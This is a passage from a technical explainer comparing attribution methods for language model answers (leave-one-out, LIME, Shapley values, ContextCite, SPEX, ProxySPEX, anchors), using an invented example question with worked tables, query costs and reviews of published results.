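Shapley values also depend on the value function. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given only the units in S. For Mia, this would mean averaging over people with and without money whenever m is missing. Deleting the words only roughly approximates this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP by default fills in missing features from a fixed reference as though they were independent of the rest, and that its results are reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

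The scale used for v can also change the conclusion. If v is the log probability of "friend's house", adding h lowers it by ln 2 in two of the six orders and raises it by ln 4 in one. These changes cancel, so h and e both score zero, and m gets the entire difference between the full and empty questions. Shapley values, like leave-one-out, can therefore miss the effect of hunger entirely.

### Why the three methods disagree

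Hunger can join four different sets of units, and each method's score for it is a weighted average of the same four changes (all invented):

| Units already present | Change in v when h joins | Weight in leave-one-out | Weight in equal-weight LIME | Weight in Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.10 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| m | +0.60 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| e, m | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
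| Score of h | | 0 | 0.125 | 0.067 |

All three scores are arithmetically correct. They differ because hunger has a different effect in each row and the methods weight the rows differently. If hunger had the same effect in all four rows, the methods would all give the same score.

Leave-one-out suits finding what a single deletion would do to the question as it stands. Equal-weight LIME suits finding a unit's average effect over all the shorter versions, and Shapley values suit dividing the difference between a full and an empty question among the units. If h matters only when m is present and e is absent, that is an interaction, and showing it takes scores for groups of units because a single score for h can't.

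### What the scores cost

For a 30-word question with single words as units, leave-one-out requires 31 wordings, which are the original and 30 deletions. Rezaee and colleagues limit LIME to 1,000 queries per prompt, a typical number, though Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing example. Exact Shapley values require all 2³⁰ subsets of the words. If a service returns only text, the total number of queries is each count times the number of replies per wording. The last column assumes 1,000 output tokens per reply at $10 per million.

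| Method | Wordings | Requests with 100 replies per wording | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 31 | 3,100 | $31 |
| LIME | about 1,000 | about 100,000 | about $1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,073,741,824 | about 107 billion | about $1.1 billion |

Calculating exact Shapley values for 30 words this way is impractical. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes estimates that need less computation, including methods that sample combinations of features and Kernel SHAP with a sample of sets. Sampling orders at random works but converges slowly. For Mia, the changes from h range from −0.10 to 0.60, so after 100 random orders its score of 0.067 would have a standard error of about 0.024. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer evaluations.

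Scoring larger units, such as phrases, saves far more. Thirty words grouped into six phrases give only 64 sets of phrases to test, so exact Shapley values would take 6,400 requests at 100 replies per set and cost $64.

Leave-one-out needs the fewest requests of the methods in the table, but regression gets more precise scores from the same number of noisy replies because every reply contributes to every unit's score. Suppose someone can make 800 requests for Mia. Leave-one-out could use 200 on each of its four wordings, giving its score for h a standard error of 0.040. Equal-weight LIME could use 100 on each of the eight sets, giving a standard error of 0.026.

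### An early test on question answering

*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sydorova, Poerner and Roth, 2019) compared leave-one-out, LIME and attention weights on a question-answering model that predates today's chat models. The model filled blanks in sentences using facts from a database and sentences from the web. The researchers scored these facts and left the question unchanged. They called their version of leave-one-out "input perturbation" and expressed the drop in score from removing a fact as a fraction of the original score.

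Their automatic test mixed each question's real facts with fake ones, which they made by inserting the question's names into facts about something else. They checked that the model couldn't answer correctly from the fake facts alone. If it then answered correctly from the mixture, the fact with the highest attribution score ought to be a real one. On 2,661 questions, the highest-scoring fact was real 97 per cent of the time for leave-one-out, 85 per cent for LIME and at most 80 per cent for attention. A fact chosen at random would have been real 55 per cent of the time.

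This is good evidence that leave-one-out worked well on this model, but weaker evidence against LIME in general. Sydorova and colleagues gave LIME 1,000 samples per question regardless of the number of facts, which could reach 5,500. A regression with more unknown weights than samples has no unique solution without a constraint such as a sparsity penalty, and they used ordinary least squares, which has no such constraint. They themselves suspected that LIME had too few samples for the questions with the most facts.

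In the human test, 25 computer science students, researchers and IT professionals completed 600 tasks. Each task showed a question, the answer two models agreed on, and the five highest-scoring facts for each model. One model was much more accurate than the other, and participants decided which list explained the answer better. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means complete confidence in the better model, leave-one-out scored 0.524, LIME 0.476 and attention 0.386.

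Attention was significantly worse than the other two, but the difference between LIME and leave-one-out was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Participants who saw leave-one-out explanations chose "difficult to say" 73 per cent of the time, which isn't surprising, because the two lists were identical in 120 of the 200 tasks. The test shows that attention misled people about which model was better, but not that leave-one-out helped them much.

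### Versions for language models

Many later methods keep the basic idea of LIME or leave-one-out and change the units, the replacements or the way they spend queries.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted the surrogate approach to answers that rely on long documents. It keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability and measures the probability p of the original answer given what remains. It then fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso, without closeness weighting, and uses the coefficients as the sentences' scores. The surrogate predicts the log-odds of the answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rather than p itself, because a linear function can give values below 0 or above 1.

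The Lasso lets ContextCite use fewer altered versions of a document than the document has sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that there were usually only a few sentences whose deletion changed the probability of a statement in the answer by a factor of two or more. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

Without the Lasso penalty, ContextCite's regression on the full Mia table would give log-odds scores of 0.49 to h, 0.49 to e and 2.69 to m. On a balanced table like this one, the penalty takes the same amount off every score. Taking off 0.50 would leave m with 2.19 and remove hunger from the explanation.

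The researchers tested ContextCite on the small models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and TyDi QA, whose questions are about whole Wikipedia articles. With 32 altered documents per answer, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. The TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many queries as ContextCite.

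One of the two tests removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the answer became. When only one sentence is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out, which scores each sentence by that same measurement, so ContextCite's advantage must come from the cases where several sentences are removed at once. The other test measured how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. ContextCite had an advantage there because it fits its surrogate to random deletions of the same kind.

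*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out for long documents, partly by using smaller models as stand-ins. It describes ContextCite as a way of approximating leave-one-out scores, but the Mia table shows that the two methods' scores can differ even with unlimited queries. Leave-one-out gives each sign of hunger a score of zero on any scale, while ContextCite's regression gives each one 0.49 before the penalty.

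A low ContextCite score can be hard to interpret. In one TyDi QA example, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia, but the highest-scoring sentence in the article scored only 0.04. The model may have known the answer from its training. But an article about a politician probably mentions his party many times, so deleting half the sentences at random would nearly always leave at least one mention for the model to use.

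ContextCite is better at finding a single sentence that controls the answer. When the researchers planted hidden instructions in documents, it ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. With Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 per cent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of a similarly small set of computer-optimized ones. The paper's summary figure of "more than 95%" therefore holds only for Llama.

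ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, which many commercial services no longer return. An outsider could instead ask the question repeatedly and use the share of replies that give the original answer, but if none of 25 replies does, the log-odds are minus infinity. Adding a small number to each count avoids this, but the scores then depend on that number.

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words instead of deleting them, so that the model still reads a complete text. ReAGent explains one output token at a time:

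1. Start with random importance scores.
2. Choose 30 per cent of the input tokens at random and replace them with words that a second model, RoBERTa, predicts for those positions.
3. Measure the drop Δp in the probability of the output token.
4. Add ln((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) to the running totals of the replaced tokens, subtract it from those of all the others, and rescale the results so that the scores add up to one.
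5. Repeat until the output token is still among the model's three most likely predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores.

Suppose the units are phrases, and replacing "had no money" lowers the probability of Mia's answer by 0.70, as much as deleting it does. One update from equal scores would then give that phrase 94 per cent of the total importance. Because the scores always add up to one, they measure shares of importance rather than the size of each effect, so some tokens will have high scores even if the answer barely depends on the input. The stopping rule is also lenient for multiple-choice questions, where an answer with a probability of only 0.20 can be among the three most likely.

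Zhao and Shan's tests included 200 questions from TellMeWhy, which asks why characters in short stories did something. They used six models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters and found ReAGent consistently more faithful than seven other methods, including LIME, attention and gradients. They also tried two other sources of replacement words, which performed poorly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from having BERT fill the gaps in MExGen. The two studies used different algorithms and tests, so it remains unclear whether using a second model to replace words helps. ReAGent also needs token probabilities, and an answer of ten tokens requires ten explanations.

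In August 2026, Rezaee and colleagues described an energy-based surrogate that needs only text and makes no queries when it explains an answer. They first collect replies from the model under study and train a neural network to give each prompt and reply a number called an energy. The network is trained to give low energy to real pairs, and high energy to mismatched pairs and to replies to the same prompt from people or other models. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences responsible for a given sentence of the reply. Training rewards it when the selected sentences fit that part of the reply well and the remaining sentences fit it badly, and penalizes it for selecting too many.

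The evidence on question answering is limited to plausibility. The researchers used GPT-4o mini's replies to questions from Reddit, medicine and law to compare their method with the judgements of five language models. In 64 to 75 per cent of cases, the method's top sentence had one of the judge's two highest scores. The sample prompts in the paper have only two to four sentences, so a sentence chosen at random would often have met this test too.

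One sample shows how little such agreement can tell us about whether the scores are right. A Reddit user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." For a sentence in the reply about boxes of cookies, the surrogate gave the question a score of 0.18 and the request for simplicity 0.82. GPT-4o mini gave the question 0.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 0.80. Either weighting could be right, since the question determined the topic and the request was probably the reason for the cookie example.

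The researchers tested faithfulness on a different task, writing short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how much better the model's new text preserved a sentence of the original biography when the model saw only the chosen facts than when it saw only the others. A version of LIME that needs only text did better on all three of their measures. Their preferred measure checks whether the new text implies the original sentence, and on it LIME led by 0.131 to 0.108 with Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.250 to 0.228 with Gemma-2-9B. Its lead was much larger on the measures based on wording.

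The surrogate's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries than LIME to explain more than 20 prompts. It takes 20,000 queries to train, while LIME takes 1,000 for each prompt. This would suit a company that has to explain thousands of similar replies. For a single surprising answer, LIME needs fewer queries and, on this evidence, is more faithful. The surrogate predicts which sentences matter from patterns in other prompts, without testing how the model responds to changes in the prompt being explained, so it could easily miss an unusual cause of an unusual answer.

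### What Shapley-type scores can't show

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the example of researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such conclusions can turn out to be no better than guesses.

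Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. They call a method linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

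The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The input being studied can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any way the user wants to test within that range and follow simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet this condition.

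Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting "raise", and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting "lower", each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that, for any rule based only on the scores:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

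The proof changes the model's local behaviour without changing the score. With only one input, a complete method's score is the output at the current value minus the average output over the baseline. If two models both output 0.80 at the current value and average 0.20 over the baseline, the input scores 0.60 in both, even if increasing it from that value raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

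Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that this problem also occurs outside the worst case. Even for a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all their tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments show that the problem occurs in practice, but none of them used language models, so they don't show how common it is in question answering.

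The theorem doesn't directly cover the Mia question either. Bilodeau and colleagues state it for continuous inputs and expect it to extend to discrete ones with more than a few values, but each of Mia's facts is either present or deleted. Still, a similar ambiguity is easy to construct. Suppose a second model gives every fact a fixed effect, with h and e each adding 0.067 to the base value of 0.20 and m adding 0.467. Its Shapley values are identical to those of the original model, so someone who had only the scores couldn't tell the two models apart. Yet deleting "hungry" from the full question would lower the second model's probability from 0.80 to 0.73 and leave the first model's unchanged, and adding "hungry" to an empty question would raise the second model's probability and lower the first's.

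Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model for it directly. For a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate L, they test whether changing one input by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. Trying n random values never produces a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five queries give at least a 92 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, and their example with ten inputs takes about 20,000.

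Questions about deleting phrases usually take far fewer requests, because there are no in-between values to search. To find out whether hunger mattered given that Mia had no money, someone only has to compare the full question with "Mia had no money." In the invented table, the probability of "friend's house" falls from 0.80 to 0.20. With 100 replies to each wording, 200 requests are enough to show clearly that hunger mattered.

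## Finding parts of a question that act together

Hunger and having no money interact in the Mia table. An interaction occurs when the combined effect of several units differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### Measuring a joint effect

The joint effect of h and m is what the two add together, minus what each adds alone:

I(h, m) = v(h, m) − v(h) − v(m) + v(none) = 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70

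The pair e and m also gets 0.70. If both joint effects applied in full, the complete question would have a "probability" of 1.50. The three-way term, −0.70, brings it back to 0.80. It records that h and e are redundant. For any set of units T, the formula is:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S)

The sum covers every subset S of T, including the empty one.

Adding the three pair terms to the equal-weight LIME fit raises its R² from 0.74 to 0.93. The prediction for the version with only m improves most, from 0.525 to about 0.29.

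A joint effect depends on what else is in the question. If the question already contains e, the joint effect of h and m is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.80 + 0.10 = 0. Shapley interactions and Banzhaf interactions, two common measures, average the joint effect over such contexts, and for h and m both averages are 0.35. The joint effect also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log probability. If each of two facts doubles a probability of 0.10 and both together quadruple it, their joint effect is 0.10 in probability but zero in log probability.

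### Too many sets to list

Three units have only four possible interactions. Thirty units have 435 pairs and about 174,000 sets of two to five units, and 100 units have about 79 million such sets. A regression that includes every interaction has to estimate a weight for each one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that list every interaction stop being practical at about 20 units.

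Their way around this is to assume that nearly all the weights are close to zero and to search for the few that aren't. For the search they rewrite the value function as a Fourier transform, a sum of fixed patterns with one pattern for each set of units T. The pattern is +1 for every version of the question that keeps an even number of T's units, and −1 for every version that keeps an odd number. The coefficient F(T) measures how strongly v follows that pattern:

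F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S∩T| × v(S)

The sum covers all 2ⁿ sets S, and |S∩T| is the number of units in T that S keeps. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results gives v exactly.

For h and m, the versions that keep both or neither have values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.80, which add up to 1.90. The values of the versions that keep exactly one add up to 1.20. The coefficient is (1.90 − 1.20) / 8 = 0.0875. Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction, 4 × 0.0875 = 0.35. For hunger alone, the same conversion gives −2 × −0.0625 = 0.125, which is its score in equal-weight LIME.

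| Units, T | Interaction term I(T) | Fourier coefficient F(T) | Share of the variation in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | −0.10 | −0.0625 | 4% |
| e | −0.10 | −0.0625 | 4% |
| m | 0 | −0.2625 | 67% |
| h, e | 0.10 | −0.0625 | 4% |
| h, m | 0.70 | 0.0875 | 7% |
| e, m | 0.70 | 0.0875 | 7% |
| h, e, m | −0.70 | 0.0875 | 7% |

All these values come from the invented table. The last column shows one reason to use Fourier coefficients. Each one's share of the variation is proportional to its square, so dropping the smallest coefficients reduces fidelity the least. Kang and colleagues also chose them because small errors in v stay small, whereas interaction terms can amplify them. A ten-unit term adds and subtracts 1,024 values, so if each value has a standard error of 0.04, the term's is about 1.3.

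A value function is sparse if only a few of its coefficients are far from zero, and it has low degree if those few involve only a few units each. The Mia table is too small to be sparse, as none of its seven coefficients is zero. But for a long document, a few dozen of the very many coefficients may be enough to approximate the value function.

### SPEX: reading interactions from designed deletions

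SPEX, which Kang and colleagues released in February 2025, borrows its search from the error-correcting codes that recover messages from noisy channels:

1. Choose 256 versions of the input in a structured pattern, so that their outputs sort all the coefficients into 256 bins and reveal the total of each bin. If the function is sparse, many bins contain just one large coefficient.
2. Flip a chosen group of units in every version, removing those that were kept and restoring those that were removed, and query the model again. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped units.
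3. Repeat with other groups. The sequence of sign changes in a bin identifies the units in its large coefficient. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs don't spoil the result.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from its bin. This can expose another large one that shared the bin.
5. Do all this with three different sorting patterns, and use the coefficients found as the surrogate.

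Flipping one unit at a time would take 100 flips for an input of 100 units, but the code needs only 40. With the unflipped set included, that makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls, the number Kang and colleagues list for their main setting at this length. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, puts the requirement at about 20,000 calls for 100 units and interactions among up to five units. Both figures are far smaller than the 79 million possible interactions, but they are still large for explaining one answer.

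Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using sentences as units and the log probability of the original answer as the score. They measured fidelity, which they call faithfulness, as R² on 10,000 random deletions. For passages of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX reached 0.63 and LIME 0.53. For passages of 8 to 15 sentences, the gap was much wider, with SPEX at 0.87 and LIME at 0.38. With so few sentences, many of the test deletions must also have been used to fit the surrogates, so the 0.87 partly reflects how well SPEX fits deletions it had already seen. LIME, which gives each sentence a single score, had the same advantage but still explained only 38 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence that interactions matter even in short inputs, at least for that model.

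A case study with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shows how interactions can help diagnose an error. The model received a version of the classic trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the five people, and had to judge whether "You should not pull the lever" was true. It wrongly answered "False" 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which fits Kang and colleagues' suspicion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

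Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that the team later tested this with fluent edits. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to near zero. This check is more persuasive than another round of deletions because the edited prompts still read normally. Changing only "pulling" and "lever" would have been a useful control, since those two words might account for the whole improvement.

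### ProxySPEX: letting decision trees do the search

ProxySPEX, from May 2025, replaces the designed deletions with random ones and the decoding with a standard machine-learning model:

1. Draw random sets of units to keep, and replace the others with a mask token.
2. Query the language model on each version.
3. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.
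4. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which takes no further queries.
5. Keep the largest coefficients, and refit their values to the data if that improves predictions on held-out versions.

Step 4 works because every branch in a tree compares versions with and without one unit. In the Mia table, the average value is 0.125 without m and 0.65 with it. The coefficient for m is half the difference, (0.125 − 0.65) / 2 = −0.2625. Branches further down the tree give the coefficients for larger sets in the same way.

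In step 5, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set on two tasks, classifying film reviews and matching images to captions.

Trees find an interaction by building it up one unit at a time, so they work best if the smaller sets inside it matter too. Butler and colleagues call this property hierarchy. To measure it, they ran SPEX on 20 examples from each of the same two tasks until its R² passed 0.9, and listed the sets with the largest coefficients. They then removed one unit at a time from each listed set and found that, on average, more than 80 per cent of the remaining sets were also on the list.

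On the Mia table, the five largest coefficients (counting the one for the empty set, which is the average of v) score 73 per cent on this measure. For example, the list includes the pair h and m but not h alone. The measure is fairly lenient, because a single unit always scores 100 per cent once the empty set is on the list, so a list with no interactions would look perfectly hierarchical. Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires every smaller subset to be on the list. It gave lower scores for longer lists, though they still read the results as strong support. Neither of their tasks was question answering, and neither model was a text generator. The trees did poorly on a function the researchers invented, which had large five-unit interactions with no smaller interactions inside them.

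### Results on question answering

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences and 50 examples from DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The DROP examples had 256 to 512 words, and each word was a unit. The main text lists two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but the appendix lists the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both datasets.

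The researchers compared ProxySPEX with the Lasso, the sparse linear regression that ContextCite also uses. They gave each method between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) altered versions, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 when n is 100 sentences. Averaged over the two question-answering datasets and the review and caption tasks, ProxySPEX had about 15 to 25 per cent higher fidelity than the Lasso. The Lasso stopped improving as the number of versions grew, as one would expect if the remaining variation came from interactions. SPEX was competitive with the Lasso only at the larger numbers of versions. The claim that ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many calls as SPEX comes from the review and caption tasks, so the saving on question answering may be different.

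A second test used each surrogate to choose a group of units, masked them, and measured how much the score changed. ProxySPEX's choices changed it over 20 per cent more than the Lasso's. An interaction surrogate has an advantage in this test because it can predict that several redundant sentences must be masked together to change the score.

Both tests used the same masking that produced the training data, which randomly removes about half the units each time. This weakens the DROP results, because a paragraph with about half its words masked is far out of distribution, while half a set of Wikipedia sentences is still readable.

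### Newer methods

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which fits trees as ProxySPEX does but calculates interactions from them much faster, particularly when the trees are deep. It can also correct for what the trees missed by estimating the interactions in the remaining errors and adding them on. This correction is noisy for larger sets of units, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, but 32 of those datasets come from a benchmark of tabular data, so the size of the gain for language models is less certain. Like its predecessors, ProxySHAP needs only a number for each altered input.

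For short multiple-choice questions, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, run the model on every masked version of the question. One of their questions, about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has nine words and four options. These 13 units give 8,192 masked versions, and the resulting interaction terms reproduce the model's output on all of them. Any 8,192 numbers can be described exactly with 8,192 terms, so this match is only arithmetic, although they treat it as a guarantee of faithfulness. Their more informative result is that the largest 3 to 5 per cent of the terms come close to reproducing all the outputs.

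They also found that these terms are fragile. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template changed the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but changed that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when a model's answer stayed the same after such a change, most of its large interactions either reversed sign or changed by at least a factor of two. Interactions among many units were the least stable, perhaps because a four-unit term combines 16 outputs and small shifts in each can add up. Anyone who plans to rely on an interaction should therefore repeat the analysis with a trivially different template and check whether the interaction persists.

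### Can a person read the result?

A list of two hundred coefficients is too long to serve as an ordinary explanation. On the HotpotQA passages of 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX's surrogate had an average of 108 coefficients, several for every sentence. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that interactions are hard for people to read. Fourier coefficients are especially hard, because the one for h and m adds to the score when both facts are missing as well as when both are present. Converting the coefficients to joint effects first makes them easier to read.

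Another way to shorten the list is to allow terms for redundancy. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses "OR" terms, which apply when at least one unit in a set is present, alongside the usual "AND" terms, which need all of them. Mia's table takes six non-zero AND terms. With OR terms it takes three, added to a starting value of 0.20: +0.70 if m is present, +0.60 if h or e is present, and −0.70 if anything is present. Lou and colleagues still typically find 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. They mask words by replacing the vectors that represent them inside the model. An outsider can't do this, but the same arithmetic works on outputs from ordinary deletions.

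In the Mia example, the model favours the friend's house when she has no money and there is some sign that she is hungry. That sentence is better than either list, but no method described here would write it, so a person has to find the rule in the numbers and then check it. Checking a pair takes only four wordings, so it is sensible to test the top few interactions on any list this way.

### When the extra calls are worth it

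An outsider rarely needs SPEX or ProxySPEX for a short commonsense question divided into phrases. For an input of 14 units, SPEX's main setting uses 21,504 calls, more than the 16,384 needed to test every possible version of the input. Butler and colleagues didn't test ProxySPEX on inputs with fewer than 60 units.

At 100 replies per wording and the same token price as before, each wording costs $1 in output. The choice for a short question is then mostly between these:

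| Wordings tested | 3 units | 6 units | 10 units | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question and single deletions | 4 | 7 | 11 | The effect of losing one unit |
| The same, plus every pair of deletions | 7 | 22 | 56 | Pairs in which one unit can replace the other |
| Every subset | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | All interactions |

The method in the middle row is good value. In Mia's example, it deletes h and e together, so it finds the hunger effect that leave-one-out misses. It can still miss a fact that appears three times. With three units, testing every subset costs only one dollar more.

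At the same rate, explaining one answer about a 100-sentence passage would cost about $31,000 with SPEX and up to $5,300 with ProxySPEX, not counting the cost of sending the passage each time. These methods make sense mainly for models that return probabilities, where one call per version is enough. Even for those models, it is cheaper to start with a linear surrogate and test its R² on deletions it was not fitted to. If R² is close to 1, interactions can explain little more.

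## Smallest sufficient wordings and edits that change the answer

An explanation can list scores, but it can also name a few units that are enough to produce the answer, or a small change that is enough to change it. Both of these alternatives work with text alone, because they only require checking whether the answer is still the same.

### Minimal sets

A set of units is sufficient if the model gives its original answer when it reads only those units. It is minimal if removing any one of them changes the answer. In the Mia table, three sets keep "friend's house" at 0.80: h with m, e with m, and all three facts together. In the other five rows its probability is 0.20 or less, so at least one of the other four options is at least as likely. Both pairs are minimal, but the full set isn't, because removing either sign of hunger leaves the answer unchanged.

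Someone can find a minimal set by deleting each unit once and putting it back if the answer changes. Suppose they delete h first and the answer doesn't change, so they leave it out. Deleting e as well leaves only m and changes the answer, so they put e back. Deleting m also changes the answer, so they put it back too and end up with e and m. If they had started with e, they would have ended up with h and m. The explanation they find depends on the order of the deletions, which has nothing to do with the model.

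A minimal change that flips the answer is a set of deletions that are all necessary. Deleting m is one such change, and deleting h and e together is another, because each breaks both sufficient pairs. Finding minimal changes this way always works if adding facts to a sufficient set never changes the answer, but that isn't guaranteed for a language model, because an extra fact can distract it.

A user who sees only "had not eaten all day" and "had no money" may wrongly conclude that "hungry" would not have worked in place of "had not eaten all day". An explanation is better if it shows both pairs, or the rule that combines them (no money plus either sign of hunger). It should also show that deleting "had no money" is enough to change the answer.

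Listing every minimal set isn't always practical, because ten units can have up to 252 of them and 30 units up to about 155 million. When there are too many to list, it is reasonable to show one set, label it as one of possibly several, and mark the units whose deletion alone changes the answer. Leave-one-out finds those units by deleting each unit in turn.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, relaxed the requirement that a set must always keep the answer. An anchor is a set of units A that nearly always keeps it, whatever happens to the rest of the input. Its precision is the probability that the model f gives an altered input z the same answer as the original input x, provided that z still contains A:

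prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A)

Precision has to be estimated from samples, so the condition for an anchor is itself a probability:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Among the sets that pass, they prefer the set A with the highest coverage, the probability that a randomly altered input contains A.

For Mia, suppose that each altered input keeps each fact with a probability of one half, and that the model always gives its most likely answer. The invented table then gives:

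| Units held fixed, A | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1 |
| h | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| e | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| m | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| h, e | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| h, m | 1 | 1/4 |
| e, m | 1 | 1/4 |
| h, e, m | 1 | 1/8 |

The two minimal pairs tie for first place, but the method returns only one. With τ at 0.70, m alone would pass and be chosen for its higher coverage, so the explanation would no longer include hunger.

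Because replies are sampled, the model gives "friend's house" only 80 per cent of the time even on the full question, so no set can reach a precision of 0.95 if each altered input gets a single reply. An outsider would have to collect several replies to each wording and compare the most common answers.

The search builds anchors up from nothing:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Extend each candidate set by one unit, in every possible way.
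3. Estimate the precision of the new candidates. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each one and spends its queries on the leaders and their closest rivals, until it can separate them to within a tolerance of 0.1.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 2. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far.
5. When no candidates remain, return the anchor with the highest coverage.

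For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the words outside A with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. In one of their examples, a model that answers questions about pictures was asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a photo of a dog. It answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture featured. A list of word scores could easily have hidden this reliance on "What".

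Anchors also helped people predict what a model would do. In a study with 26 students, participants saw one explanation for each of two pictures and then predicted the model's answers to new questions, or chose "I don't know". With anchors, 93 and 99 per cent of their predictions were right, compared with 58 and 76 per cent with LIME. But they attempted only about 30 per cent of the questions with anchors, compared with 72 and 54 per cent with LIME, so they seem to have learned from the anchors when not to guess.

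An anchor for a borderline answer can be almost as long as the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a model put a person's chance of earning over $50,000 at 57 per cent. The anchor lists nine conditions, and a reader learns little from it except that the case was close.

### What anchors cost

Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that a set's precision is at least 0.95 takes 59 altered inputs, even if all of them give the original answer. A 30-word question has 30 candidate sets in the first round and up to 290 in the second, although KL-LUCB drops the weak ones early. Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation with 2018 models.

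Language models are slower to explain. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per input for Llama 3 8B on short film reviews. Their method cut this to 59 seconds and used 87 per cent fewer samples. It stores a half-finished anchor for each input it has already explained. For a new input, it looks up the most similar stored one, swaps each word in the old anchor for the closest word in the new text, and adds words until the precision is high enough. For example, it might replace "nice" from one review's anchor with "best" as the starting point for another.

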